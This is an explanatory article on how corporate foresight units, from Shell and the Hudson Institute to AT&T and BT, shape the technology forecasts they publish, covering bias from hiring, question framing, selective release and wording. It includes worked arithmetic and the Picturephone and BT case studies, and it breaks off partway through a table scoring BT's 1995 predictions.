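# How corporate foresight units shape the technology forecasts they publish

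## What is a corporate foresight unit, and what does it publish?

A corporate foresight unit is a group within a company that studies the future of its technology, market or surroundings. Some units make their predictions public. In January 2002 the BBC ran predictions by Ian Pearson, the "futurologist" of the British telephone company BT. *Peering into the future* (Wakefield, 2002) led with his prediction that by 2010 a robot would pass its GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at sixteen. Other units write for a few senior readers inside the company. In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Shell described possible disruptions to the oil supply to senior executives, in person and in papers with a restricted circulation. Ged Davis, by then head of Shell's scenario team, recalled these briefings in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* (2002).

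Telephone companies, oil companies and technology firms have published some of this work for decades. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), now publish forecasts about their own technology. Outsiders have good reason to read this work because its writers know the industry from the inside, but those writers are also employed by a company that gains or loses from what readers believe. How much this has biased the forecasts depends partly on what kind of statement the company made, and people use the terms for these statements loosely.

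### Forecasts, scenarios, outlooks and targets

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen by a given date, with or without a probability. A scenario is a description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. An outlook is a regular report of quantified projections, such as an oil company's yearly energy outlook. A target is a result a company says it will try to reach by a given date.

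Suppose analysts at a truck maker believe about a third of new heavy trucks sold in the European Union in 2035 will run on batteries. The company could publish that belief in any of the four forms.

| Form | What the company might print | What a reader could check in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 70 percent chance that at least 30 percent of new heavy trucks sold in the EU in 2035 will be battery-electric." | Whether the share reached 30 percent |
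| Scenario | "In *Quiet Roads*, cities shut out diesel and a third of new trucks run on batteries by 2035. In *Long Haul*, the grid falls behind and diesel holds on." | Whether either story resembles what happened |
| Outlook | "Battery-electric share of new heavy trucks in the EU: 14 percent in 2030, 33 percent in 2035." | How far each figure was from the true share |
| Target | "A third of the trucks we sell in 2035 will be battery-electric." | Whether the company sold what it promised |

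A forecast gives critics the most to check. An outlook gives them almost as much, since every figure in it has a year attached, but outlooks usually rest on assumptions, such as governments keeping their present laws, and many include several cases. If the numbers turn out badly, the publisher can answer that the laws changed or that another case fitted better. Readers can hold the company to its figures only if it said beforehand which case it expected.

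Whether a company meets a target depends on its effort as well as its foresight. The truck maker may fall short because its analysts misread the market or because its board lost interest. A target that uses the word "will" also looks like a forecast, and a journalist may report it as one.

Scenarios are the hardest to score, and their writers intend this. Shell says on its website that its scenarios are "absolutely not predictions or expectations of what will happen", and that they are not statements of what should happen either. The truck maker's two stories cover both a fast change and a slow one, so almost any result will somewhat resemble one of them. Nothing in them shows that the analysts thought *Quiet Roads* was more likely. Readers can still examine which futures the company chose to describe, which it left out, and which it made attractive.

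There is a serious argument for accepting that loss. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) argues that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts do reasonably well until the world changes in a major way, which is when errors do the most harm. A manager who has thought through two or three different worlds may cope better than one who relies on a single number. But this argument is about decisions inside the company, and it gives an outsider no way to tell whether the company's planners see the future any better than anyone else's do.

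### How the methods reached companies

Scenario writing came out of planning for nuclear war. Herman Kahn was a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military after the Second World War. strategy+business traces the method to the late 1940s, when Kahn began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) dates RAND's use of scenarios as a working technique to about a decade later.

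Kahn and Irwin Mann explained the reasoning behind scenarios in a survey of methods they wrote in the 1950s. They separated "statistical uncertainty", the chance variation that mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty", which arose because people started from different assumptions and wanted different things. No calculation could put a probability on real uncertainty, but a scenario was a way of working on it. The writer asked how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

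RAND also produced Delphi, a method that did yield dates and numbers. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* credits it to Olaf Helmer, who developed it at RAND in the late 1950s and co-founded the institute in 1968. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own, usually over several rounds. In the RAND paper *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) reported six experiments and suggested business planning as one possible use.

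Kahn left RAND in 1961 to start the Hudson Institute, a think tank that soon sold its work to companies. Fosbrook traces this business through Hudson's archive. From May 1964, companies could pay between $5,000 and $25,000 to join the institute's Futures Program, which gave them reports, newsletters and seminars. IBM and Lockheed were among the clients in the first year. *The Year 2000*, which Kahn published with Anthony Wiener in 1967, became an unplanned bestseller. In December 1969 Hudson began a study of the future of the corporation, paid for by nearly 100 multinationals, including Coca-Cola and General Electric. Meanwhile, the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI, was adapting scenario planning for wider business use. SRI's *Scenario planning* names Shell, ARCO and DuPont as users.

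Companies were buying because their planners had lost faith in their existing forecasts, which projected recent figures for sales, energy use and national income forward. Energy firms had relied on such forecasts in the 1960s when they invested in chemicals and nuclear power, and according to a Shell planning director whom Fosbrook cites, they ended up with far too much capacity. Shell had set up a department called Group Planning in 1959, whose staff ran five-year forecasts on a computer model. According to Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on the company's scenario archive, two Shell planners joined a Hudson exercise in 1967 that looked ahead to the year 2000 and tested whether growth could go on forever.

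Fosbrook finds that once about a hundred corporations were financing Hudson's scenarios, the scenarios tended more toward steady growth and prosperity, with fewer of the dark elements of *The Year 2000*. Hudson may have given its clients the futures they liked. But Kahn was already optimistic about economic growth before the corporate study began, so optimistic companies may have hired an optimist. We can't tell which explanation is right from the sequence of events alone.

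### Where the units sit and who reads them

Ian Pearson, BT's futurologist, worked at Adastral Park, a research site near Ipswich. Silicon Republic reported on one of his briefings to journalists there and called him a computer expert. The site suited his method. *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (Nova, 2006) excerpts an interview in which he described collecting news of research as soon as he learned of it, combining the pieces, and working out what products companies might make from them in a decade or so. Someone who works this way hears early about what engineers can build, but a laboratory is a poor place to find out whether customers will pay for it.

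Deutsche Telekom also put its foresight work in a laboratory, which it ran with a university. *Corporate Foresight* (2010) describes the laboratory's "Technology Radar", one of several tools that helped it choose topics to develop. Shell's planners, by contrast, worked close to top management. Davis reports that by the early 2000s the managing directors required every strategic planning unit to show that its strategy would hold up under the company's global scenarios. A company can also place foresight staff in communications, where their audience is the press, or in public policy, where it is legislators and regulators. People move between such departments. Davis, for example, had run Shell's investor relations from 1990 to 1994.

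Readers outside the company are often people it does business with. BT's futurologist spoke to senior managers, but Travolution's *Travel Booking*, a trade-press profile, noted that large companies and governments listened most attentively. For a telephone company, large companies are customers, and governments are both customers and regulators.

Companies don't publish most of their internal foresight, because they have little wish to inform rivals about a market they have paid to understand. Shell says it publishes scenarios to help governments, academics and businesses think about long-term challenges. The first Shell scenarios also went to policymakers in Britain and the United States, to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. Andersson interprets the scenarios as tools of influence for a company whose position was under attack. Both accounts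 can be true, since a briefing can be useful to a minister and also serve the company that wrote it.

Units also publish for more mundane reasons. Planners at Bell Canada, who ran six Delphi studies around the start of the 1970s, traded their reports with planners elsewhere. Outside experts on such panels commonly received a copy of the results in return for taking part, so keeping a study secret was hardly practical. Bell Canada's planners also found that colleagues mistook the panels' answers for company policy, despite a plain disclaimer in the reports, and they warned against letting public relations staff hand out the studies as promotion.

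Somebody decides which of a foresight unit's results to publish. If that person withholds some because of their content, this is selective publication, which can mislead readers even when everything published is reported honestly.

### Three influences on a forecast

A forecaster or their employer has a stake in a forecast when either gains or loses from people believing it, whether or not it is accurate. The most obvious stakes are commercial. A truck maker that has built a battery plant will sell more electric trucks if fleet owners expect diesel to fade by 2035, and it will borrow on better terms if lenders expect the same. That expectation would hurt a truck maker that still has a diesel engine plant to pay off.

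A unit that exists partly to get its company's name into newspapers has a reason to forecast large changes and early dates, even when the company sells nothing that depends on them, because those are the forecasts editors will print. Newspapers will run a story about a robot sitting exams, but not a forecast that schools in 2010 will look much as they did in 2002, though the second may be the better forecast.

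A foresight unit's institutional position is its place in the company: who hires the forecasters, who edits their drafts, and who can ignore them. This position can improve a forecast. Directors who are about to spend a billion dollars on a factory want to know whether its products will sell, and they will lose money if their analysts just tell them what they want to hear. The same directors may want the public to hear something else, which can create a private-public gap, a difference between what a company's analysts conclude internally and what the company tells the public.

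### Error, bias and what it takes to keep score

A wrong forecast is weak evidence that any of this has happened, because every forecaster makes errors, some too high and some too low. Biased forecasts tend to miss in the same direction.

Suppose the truck maker has published five yearly outlooks, and their figures for electric sales missed by +4, −5, +2, −3 and +1 percentage points, where a plus sign means the figure was too high. The average size of the miss is 3 points, and the average with the signs included is −0.2. A competitor's five outlooks missed by +4, +5, +2, +3 and +1, so both averages are 3 points. The two companies are equally inaccurate, but only the competitor shows a lean, because all its figures were too high.

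Consistent errors in one direction do not establish a motive. Five outlooks that all failed to foresee the same recession will all be too high, but this is closer to one mistake than five. Forecasters who share a mistaken assumption will also err together. To attribute the errors to the company's financial interest, a critic needs more evidence, such as errors in the direction that benefits the company, and preferably a comparison with forecasters who had the same information but nothing to gain.

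This arithmetic is possible only if each forecast has a date and describes an event clearly enough to be marked right or wrong. Travolution's profile reports Pearson's belief that people who work with their brains at desks will become redundant because machines will do their jobs for free. That forecast has no date, so it can never be proved wrong. The GCSE forecast is much better because it names a year and a public examination, but it doesn't specify whether a program on a server counts as a robot, whether the robot must read the printed paper itself, or how many subjects it must take. Forecasters who want to be marked fairly settle such points in advance.

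Probabilities make a forecaster's record easier to judge. The most common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The truck maker's 70 percent forecast would score 0.09 if electric trucks reached the 30 percent mark and 0.49 if they fell short, while someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25 every time. One bad score means little, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten, but the average over many forecasts begins to distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones.

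Calculating that average requires the full list of the unit's predictions, including the ones everyone has forgotten. Say a unit made 40 forecasts and 12 came true, a success rate of 30 percent. If its press office later publishes an anniversary brochure with ten of the successes and two of the failures, a reader who has only the brochure will put the rate at 83 percent.

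## How can a company's interests change a forecast when its forecasters are sincere?

A company's published forecasts can favor its interests even when its forecasters are honest, because managers decide who does the forecasting, which question the forecasters answer, how to define the event, which range of futures to show, which results to release and how to word them.

### Who makes the forecast

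People who expect electric trucks to succeed are more likely to apply to a company that makes them, and managers who agree are more likely to hire and promote these applicants. Employees who change their minds tend to leave. After some years, the company's foresight unit may be full of sincere optimists, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

Personal convictions can affect professional forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) reprints the abstract of a study by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert, who matched economists in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated forecasters projected economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated ones did. The Republican-affiliated forecasters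 were also less accurate during those presidencies, so their extra optimism did not come from better insight. An employer who happened to hire from one party would therefore get different growth forecasts without telling anyone what to predict. But the bias did not extend to inflation or unemployment, and party loyalty is not the same as faith in a technology. The study also does not show that convictions usually affect professional forecasts.

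### What the forecasters answer

Suppose the truck maker's analysts expect battery trucks to take 45 percent of the market in 2035 if governments build the planned charging network on time, and 25 percent if they don't. They put the chance of the network being built on time at 40 percent, so their overall forecast is 33 percent (0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 25). If the company asks only for the market share with the network in place, the analysts will answer 45 percent. If a maker of diesel engines asks the same analysts for the share with the network delayed, they will answer 25 percent. Both answers are honest, but the published forecast will probably mention the condition only in a footnote.

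A company's definitions can also change its forecast. If it expects electric cars to take 33 percent of the market and plug-in hybrids another 9 percent, it can raise its forecast for electric cars to 42 percent by counting the hybrids as "electric."

*The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) follows an English council that was choosing software to manage its dealings with the public. The council asked Gartner, a firm that sells research on information technology, about the supplier the council favored. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the supplier, and one of them advised against its proposal. The supplier answered that Gartner had no category for its product. Another Gartner analyst then met the company and was impressed, but the council, where some staff already had doubts, dropped it. The case shows how much power comes with drawing the boundaries of a market, which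 most readers of a forecast never think to question. It is not an example of self-interest bending a definition, because Gartner was not selling the software.

The choice of scenarios can also skew a forecast. The truck maker might publish three, at 30, 40 and 50 percent, and leave out one at 20. All three published scenarios are possible, but many readers will take the middle one as the company's best guess.

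A company can also publish a number that its analysts produced for another purpose. Say the analysts estimate a share of 33 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the factory manager wants to know what share to prepare for. If each point of shortage costs three times as much as a point of surplus, the manager should prepare for about 40 percent, which has a 75 percent chance of being enough. If surplus costs three times as much as shortage, the figure falls to about 26 percent. Either figure would be sensible for planning but poor as a prediction. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* suggests that unequal costs of this kind explain much of the bias that economists find in surveys, and argues that the usual tests can hardly distinguish such forecasters from irrational ones.

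### Which results the company releases

Selective publication can do more damage than any of this. Suppose ten analysts each estimate the year battery trucks will first outsell diesel ones. Their estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of four years. If the company publishes the average, its error will have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 years.

Suppose ten analysts at a company independently estimate when a technology will arrive, and their errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of four years. If the company publishes only the earliest estimate, its forecast will be about six years too early on average, even though every analyst gave an honest estimate. This is because the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and 1.54 × 4 is 6.2. The published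 date would be too late only if all ten estimates were too late, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

The bias grows with the number of analysts in the unit. The earliest of three estimates is 3.4 years too early on average, and the earliest of thirty is 8.2 years too early. Real analysts read the same reports and talk to each other, so they share some of their errors, which reduces the bias. If half the variance of each analyst's error is common to all ten, the earliest estimate is a little over four years too early on average. If the diesel company publishes the latest of the same estimates, its date will be too late by the same amount.

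If a company publishes the earliest of its analysts' ten estimates, readers could correct for the selection by moving the date later, but they seldom know how many estimates there were or that the company picked the earliest. The company may not have chosen deliberately. The analyst with the earliest date may simply give the liveliest talk, so conference organizers invite her back and reporters quote her.

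### How the press office words it

If an analyst gives battery trucks a 10 percent chance of outselling diesel trucks by 2031, the press office can write that they "could overtake diesel as early as 2031". The analyst may well approve the sentence because it is true, but readers can't infer the 10 percent figure from it. Adding a disclaimer may not help much, as Bell Canada's planners found with their Delphi reports.

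Loose wording also helps a forecaster defend a prediction after its date has passed. Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 people at an industry conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be "a mainstream activity" on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. About ten years later he asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. He then asked who had a large share of "hybrid or blended" courses, saw a few more hands, and concluded that part of what he had predicted was coming. He had also expected Western Governors University, a new online university, to have a dramatic effect on higher education, and he now argued that it had at least shaken things up.

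The forecast about distance learning was fairly good because it gave a year and a percentage. But the word "mainstream" was vague, and he used that vagueness to defend the forecast. He deserves some credit for bringing up the old predictions at all.

### What a forecaster gains by standing out or blending in

An employer can also affect forecasts through what it rewards. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models how forecasters would behave if they wanted to win a contest or look well informed, rather than just to be accurate.

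Their starting point is an honest forecaster with two kinds of information: an estimate that everyone in the field shares, and a private signal, such as the result of an unpublished battery test. Her forecast is a weighted average:

honest forecast = w × private signal + (1 − w) × common estimate, where w = τ / (τ + ν)

Here τ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the forecaster's private signal, and ν is the precision of the common estimate. If the common estimate for battery trucks is 30 percent, her signal indicates 40 percent, and the two are equally precise, then w is 0.5 and she forecasts 35 percent.

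Now suppose a newspaper will write up whoever comes closest. Her many rivals also give weight to the common estimate, so their forecasts cluster around 30. If the true figure is near 30, she will share the attention with many of them, but if it is well above 30, she will have few rivals. Moving slightly above 35 barely lowers her chance of being right, because the probability curve is flat at its peak, and even a small move reduces the competition. She therefore puts extra weight on her signal. When everyone reasons this way, the weight settles at (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν, which is about 0.62 in this example, so she publishes 36.2 percent.

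Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Suppose readers assume the forecaster is honest and would infer from a forecast of 35 percent that her signal was 40. She expects the true figure to be around 35, so a signal of 40 will probably look about five points too high. She would rather seem to have had a signal of 35, so she publishes 32.5, as an honest forecaster with that signal would. This cuts the weight on her signal to w², or 0.25.

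A forecaster who shades her figure misleads only naive readers. Those who understand her incentive stop trusting the exact figure, and she can then credibly tell them only something coarse, such as "higher than the common estimate". Such forecasts are unbiased, but they leave out some of what she knows. The direction of the incentive also depends on what forecasters know about their own talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that those who are confident of it have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people's estimates naturally vary more.

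In the studies reviewed, forecasts tended to err toward exaggeration, as the contest theory predicts, though some economists doubted that the earlier tests were strong enough to show this. Forecasters who exaggerate on purpose aren't sincere, but the same pattern could arise among sincere forecasters if those who trust their own information too much win prizes and get calls from reporters, while the others find different work.

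Competition for attention should make forecasts more extreme in both directions, pessimistic as well as optimistic. If her signal had been 20 percent, the honest forecast would have been 25 percent and the contest forecast 23.8 percent. A lean toward large changes and early dates needs an additional cause, such as editors who print only one kind of forecast. The 2006 model also leaves out forecasters who profit from what readers do with a forecast, such as a company that needs orders for its battery plant. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later added bias to the same framework.

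### Do forecasters who live by publicity stray further?

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested this on economists. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right. Forecasters with the same information all publish the same number if only accuracy counts, but if only publicity counts, they spread out until the share predicting each outcome equals its probability. In that case, if a hundred economists all see a 10 percent chance of recession, ten of them will predict one.

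In a working version of their paper, Laster and colleagues analyzed 1,197 December forecasts of the next year's growth in American output, which 129 firms made over twenty years. The forecasts came from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that names the firm behind each one. The researchers guessed how the groups would rank from what each type of employer needs. Industrial companies such as Ford and DuPont mostly use forecasts for planning, while independent consultants rely on their names to sell their work.

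| Forecaster's employer | Average distance from the consensus, in percentage points of growth |
|---|---|
| Independent forecasting firms | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Others, including government agencies and insurers | 0.45 |
| Econometric modelers | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

The independents strayed more than twice as far from the consensus as the industrial corporations did, and made the largest errors. Straying rarely improved accuracy. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. The business press still rewarded straying by featuring the latest winner and not drawing attention to the worst performers.

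This supports the publicity theory only indirectly, because people with unusual opinions may prefer to work for themselves. Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the Wall Street Journal's panel and also found signs that independents made more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions, but the same preference could also explain their result. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individuals revise their forecasts too far, including people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. Such people presumably gain little from publicity, so overconfidence may explain part of the pattern.

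The economist Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange rate forecasts tilted toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer, a bias he called "wishful expectations". Laster and colleagues also looked for this bias in the growth forecasts and found almost no sign of it. The type of employer explained less than 1 percent of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus, compared with 10 percent of the variation in how far they were from it. But Ito could compare importers with exporters, who benefit from opposite movements in the exchange rate. The growth data didn't separate firms that gained more from a strong economy from firms that gained less, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

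An economist who predicts next year's growth will soon turn out right or wrong, but nobody can check a technology forecast for 2035 in time to affect this year's invitations. The paper's "Rolodex hypothesis" therefore seems to fit technology forecasts better. It holds that journalists keep the numbers of a consistent optimist and a consistent pessimist, and call them whether or not they have been right. Forecasters who succeed this way would miss in the same direction year after year.

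### Forecasts as a way of gathering money and allies

Some sociologists study what people do with forecasts rather than whether the forecasts come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when it has not yet proved useful and its backers need investors to keep funding it. Harro van Lente, one of the founders of this approach, wrote that "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". He and Arie Rip studied membrane technology, which is used to filter liquids and gases, and found that firms and governments entered the field partly because they feared falling behind competitors. Their spending then convinced others that the field was real.

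Pollock and Williams quote Geels and Smit, who argue that early promises are too optimistic because innovators set them high to attract sponsors, not because forecasters are ignorant. If Geels and Smit are right, forecasts from people who are raising money should be too high, especially when there is no product to test them against.

The approach also explains the use of forecasts much better than their accuracy. An engineer whose battery will work and one whose battery will fail both need investors, and they will make much the same promises. The theory explains why both make them and why people listen, but an investor can't use it to decide which engineer to believe or how many years to add to the date. Pollock and Williams themselves complain that existing accounts do little to separate successful claims from failed ones except in hindsight. The approach can explain a forecast's accuracy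 only when the forecast comes true because people act on it, as some researchers say happened with Moore's law, the prediction of steady growth in the complexity of microchips.

Researchers also disagree about whether failed promises harm the people who make them. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argue that people can be held to account for their promises and that unrealistic ones damage their credibility. Pollock and Williams doubt that this applies to long-range predictions, which may be too distant and uncertain for anyone to be blamed. The Gartner session fits their view, since the audience laughed at the failed predictions and the analyst went on with his talk, although he had chosen to raise them himself before a friendly crowd.

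### What to look for in a company's record

Each way of influencing a forecast should leave a different pattern, and most of these patterns are reversed at companies that want the public to expect little change.

| Source of the lean | If the company gains from a high figure | If it gains from a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Internal and published forecasts are both too high | Both are too low |
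| Question | Forecasts assume favorable conditions that seldom arrive | Forecasts assume obstacles that soon disappear |
| Definition | The forecast comes true only on a broad definition | The forecast comes true only on a narrow one |
| Range | Results often fall below the lowest case shown | Results often rise above the highest case shown |
| Release | Published figures are above the internal average | Published figures are below it |
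| Wording | Small chances become "could happen by" | Large chances become "remains uncertain" |

A unit that competes for attention is likely to make bold forecasts that miss by a lot, sometimes in both directions, while one that wants to look sound is likely to stay close to the common view, even when its own information suggests something different. If the common view in its industry is that little will change, the second kind of unit will understate change, although nobody in the company wants it to.

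A critic has to work out which direction the company's interest favors before looking at the errors, because someone who picks the interest afterward can explain any error. This can be difficult because companies often want different readers to believe different things. A maker of electric trucks, for example, would like fleet owners to think that diesel has no future and the finance ministry to think that electric trucks still need a subsidy.

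A company's published dates can be too early year after year because it hires optimists or because it releases forecasts selectively, and the published forecasts alone may not show which. Internal documents can distinguish the two, because the internal forecasts will be more accurate than the published ones if the company hides less welcome estimates, but will contain the same errors if its forecasters are sincere optimists.

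## What did telephone companies gain from predicting the future in public?

A telephone is useful only if other people have one too, so a company launching a new kind of phone needs its first customers to believe that many more will follow. AT&T, the regulated monopoly that ran most of the American telephone system, faced this problem with the Picturephone, a desk telephone with a small screen and a camera. BT's futurologists had no single product to promote and made predictions about almost everything.

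### A million Picturephones by 1980

AT&T first showed the Picturephone to the public on April 20, 1964, with a call between the New York World's Fair and Disneyland. Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone* reprints the company's publicity, which promised people who tried the Picturephone "a novel personal experience". But Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* reprints a report from that July in which the company said it could not yet hope to serve homes or offices, partly because one picture needed as much capacity as 125 voice calls.

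In the same year, AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. About 70 people used the booths in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*. The booths were gone by 1968.

By 1969, AT&T's engineers had a better Picturephone, and its executives had grown more confident. That year Bell Labs, AT&T's research and development arm, published *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of its magazine. In it Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the turn of the century, much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He also expected it to replace many shopping and business trips, and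 hoped it would stop city traffic from getting worse.

Commercial service began in Pittsburgh on July 1, 1970. The first set cost $160 a month and each additional set $50. Customers also paid 25 cents a minute after the first half hour of calls, according to Hackaday's *Where Are Our Video Phones* (2022). Invention & Technology reports that company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Growing from 100,000 to a million in five years would have required an increase of 58 percent a year.

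NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T as expecting "perhaps one million sets in use" and a service that "may be a billion dollar business by 1980". A billion dollars a year from a million sets is about $83 a month per set, roughly half the launch price of a first set. At launch prices, ignoring charges for extra minutes, the average would be that low only if about seven in ten sets were the cheaper additional ones. So AT&T was probably counting on either offices with several sets or lower prices.

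The "perhaps" and the "may" are easy to drop in retelling. *And now this* (Hochheiser, 2015) described AT&T as "confidently predicting a million sets in use within the decade". Hochheiser was the company's corporate historian and may have had bolder statements in mind.

A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. Chicago, a larger market, peaked at 453 in early 1973. The two cities together never had as many as 500 sets, half a percent of the number forecast for 1975. AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationally in 1973, after spending around $500 million on the project.

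### Did managers distort the research?

A. Michael Noll, an engineer who worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s and later did market research at AT&T, blamed the company's managers. NYU's *The PicturePhone* quotes his 1992 complaint that once top management has committed itself to a product, "market research will be distorted" so that only the positive findings appear. If he was right, research was reported selectively within the company, and directors who saw only the good results could have made a wildly optimistic forecast in good faith.

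Noll's accounts are hard to reconcile, though. In a 1992 article for the New York Times, he wrote that AT&T's market research had shown that people did not want the Picturephone, and that business customers mostly needed a way to send graphics. In *Memories*, however, Noll (2015) wrote that the only consumer research was the demonstration at the World's Fair, and blamed a belief that "Bell Labs knew best". These are different failures, because managers can't distort or suppress the findings of research they never commissioned. He may have meant business research in 1992 and household research in 2015.

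He also has a personal stake in the subject. By his own account, Bell Labs told him to leave in the 1970s, after he concluded that its parent company's residential customers were subsidizing its business customers. But he also admitted that he had been taken with the Picturephone himself, and he designed the one in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The trial that Bell Labs did publish supports a milder version of his complaint. In February 1969 it began putting 41 sets into the offices of Westinghouse, an electrical company, in Pittsburgh and New York. The magazine called the users' response "enthusiastic". But these users could call colleagues on all the other sets from the start, while a paying customer in Pittsburgh had 32 other sets to call a year after the launch. The trial was meant to test the system and see whether customers liked its features, not whether they would pay $160 a month.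 Molnar's other evidence came from regular users at Bell Labs and AT&T headquarters, who worked for the company that was about to sell the service.

Research like this could produce a favorable answer without anyone altering a result. Noll polled his lecture audiences in the years before 1992 and found that some people wanted to see the person at the other end of the line, but very few wanted to be seen. If researchers had asked only about seeing the other person, they would have concluded that there was a market.

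### Could the price explain it?

Other writers blame the price, the network or the picture. The screen was about five inches across and showed a black-and-white image with half the lines of ordinary television. Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, argued that the failure had little to do with technology or cost, because most people had little need to see each other on the telephone. AT&T's next attempt seems to support him. The color model it launched in 1992, described in NYU's *The Videophone 2500*, also sold badly.

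But that model cost $1,500, and its buyers again had hardly anyone to call, so price or the lack of other users could still explain its failure. Video calls became common later, when people could make them on phones and computers they already owned. This suggests that cost and the lack of other users mattered more than Noll allowed. Molnar's prediction was still wrong, because video calls were not common by its deadline, the end of the century.

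Price explains the poor sales better than it explains the bad forecast. AT&T set the price, and it knew what the picture looked like and how few people an early customer could call, so its forecasters could have taken all of this into account. They may have expected costs to fall quickly, since the 1969 special issue discusses cheaper circuits and ways of sending less data. But the booths, the company's one test on the paying public, had gone badly, and its executives became more confident anyway. That fits Noll's account of management commitment, although a set on your own desk is much more convenient than a booth across town.

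AT&T may also have wanted to impress its regulators. Noll recalls that the company had to tell them what its research was good for, and Molnar's hopes for city traffic would have suited that audience. There is no sign, however, that the private expectations of AT&T's leaders differed from the company's public forecasts. Hochheiser writes that AT&T had become convinced every desk would have a video telephone, and it spent accordingly.

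### BT predicts almost everything

In January 1995 Peter Cochrane and Ian Pearson, both of BT Laboratories, published "200 futures for 2020" in a British engineering journal. The list ranged from electronic shopping and distance learning to cities deep underground and regular crewed missions to Mars. *Back to the Future* (2025), by Cerillion, a company that sells software to telephone operators, revisited the list thirty years later.

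Pearson later wrote *Technology Timeline* (2000) for BT's own technology journal. He began by admitting that nobody knows exactly what life will be like in 2020, "but it is always fun guessing". A few sentences later he predicted that by 2020 "we will have synthetic intelligent life forms sharing our planet", perhaps with legal rights, and that they would have caught up with human intelligence overall before then. None of this had happened by 2020, though AI has come much closer on intelligence since. BT put a special millennium edition of the journal on the web with an interactive timeline. In *The future according to BT*, a short notice in the trade press, Chase wrote that some of the edition "verges on the self-promotional" but recommended it as stimulating.

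Ian Neild, who edited the next timeline in 2005, explained its purpose: "The timeline enables organisations to design technology and products with future customers in mind". He added that studying the future of education or lifestyles would affect how BT developed its broadband network. The announcement, which a blog reposted as *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), gave more space to holographic televisions, custom-designed pets and a village on the moon by 2040 than to these purposes.

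Reporters liked this material. *Ian Pearson*, a profile by Speakers Den, an agency that promotes him as a speaker, credits him with more than 675 television and radio appearances, probably including some after he left BT in 2007. In 2005 he told the Observer that programmers might one day build airplanes that were afraid of crashing. He had told BBC News that the robot he expected to pass its GCSEs would be ready a few years later for A levels, the exams English pupils take at eighteen, and a few years after that for a degree. In the same interview he made the much duller prediction that video conferencing, which few people were using, might get a boost in 2002.

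### How accurate was BT?

The 2005 announcement said BT's first timeline, from the early 1990s, was 80 to 90 percent accurate. Profiles of Pearson have since given his accuracy as 85 percent. The reposted version of the announcement doesn't say who scored the predictions or what counted as correct. As examples, it says only that the predictions "touched on" text messages, email spam and web search engines, so a reader can't tell whether the timeline gave a date for search engines or just mentioned that people would need help finding things.

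Cerillion's article describes what happened to nine of the dated predictions from 1995, which allows a small check of their accuracy. In the table below, a prediction counts as correct only if the thing predicted existed, in the form and to the extent described, by the year given. Where a prediction's wording is ambiguous, the table notes the ambiguity.

| Prediction | Year | What happened | Verdict |
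|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband ISDN and ATM switches, two network technologies, in widespread use | 1998 | ATM found niche uses before internet technology overtook both | Miss |
| Virtual reality in living areas | 1999 | Home virtual reality barely existed | Miss |
| Computers faster than 10 trillion operations a second | 2004 | IBM unveiled one in 2001 | Hit |
| Natural-language information retrieval at home | 2005 | The search engine Ask Jeeves took plain questions from 1996 but often answered badly | Depends on whether it had to work well |
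| Many scattered people sharing a virtual space | 2005 | The online world Second Life had opened, on ordinary screens | Depends on whether a flat screen counts |
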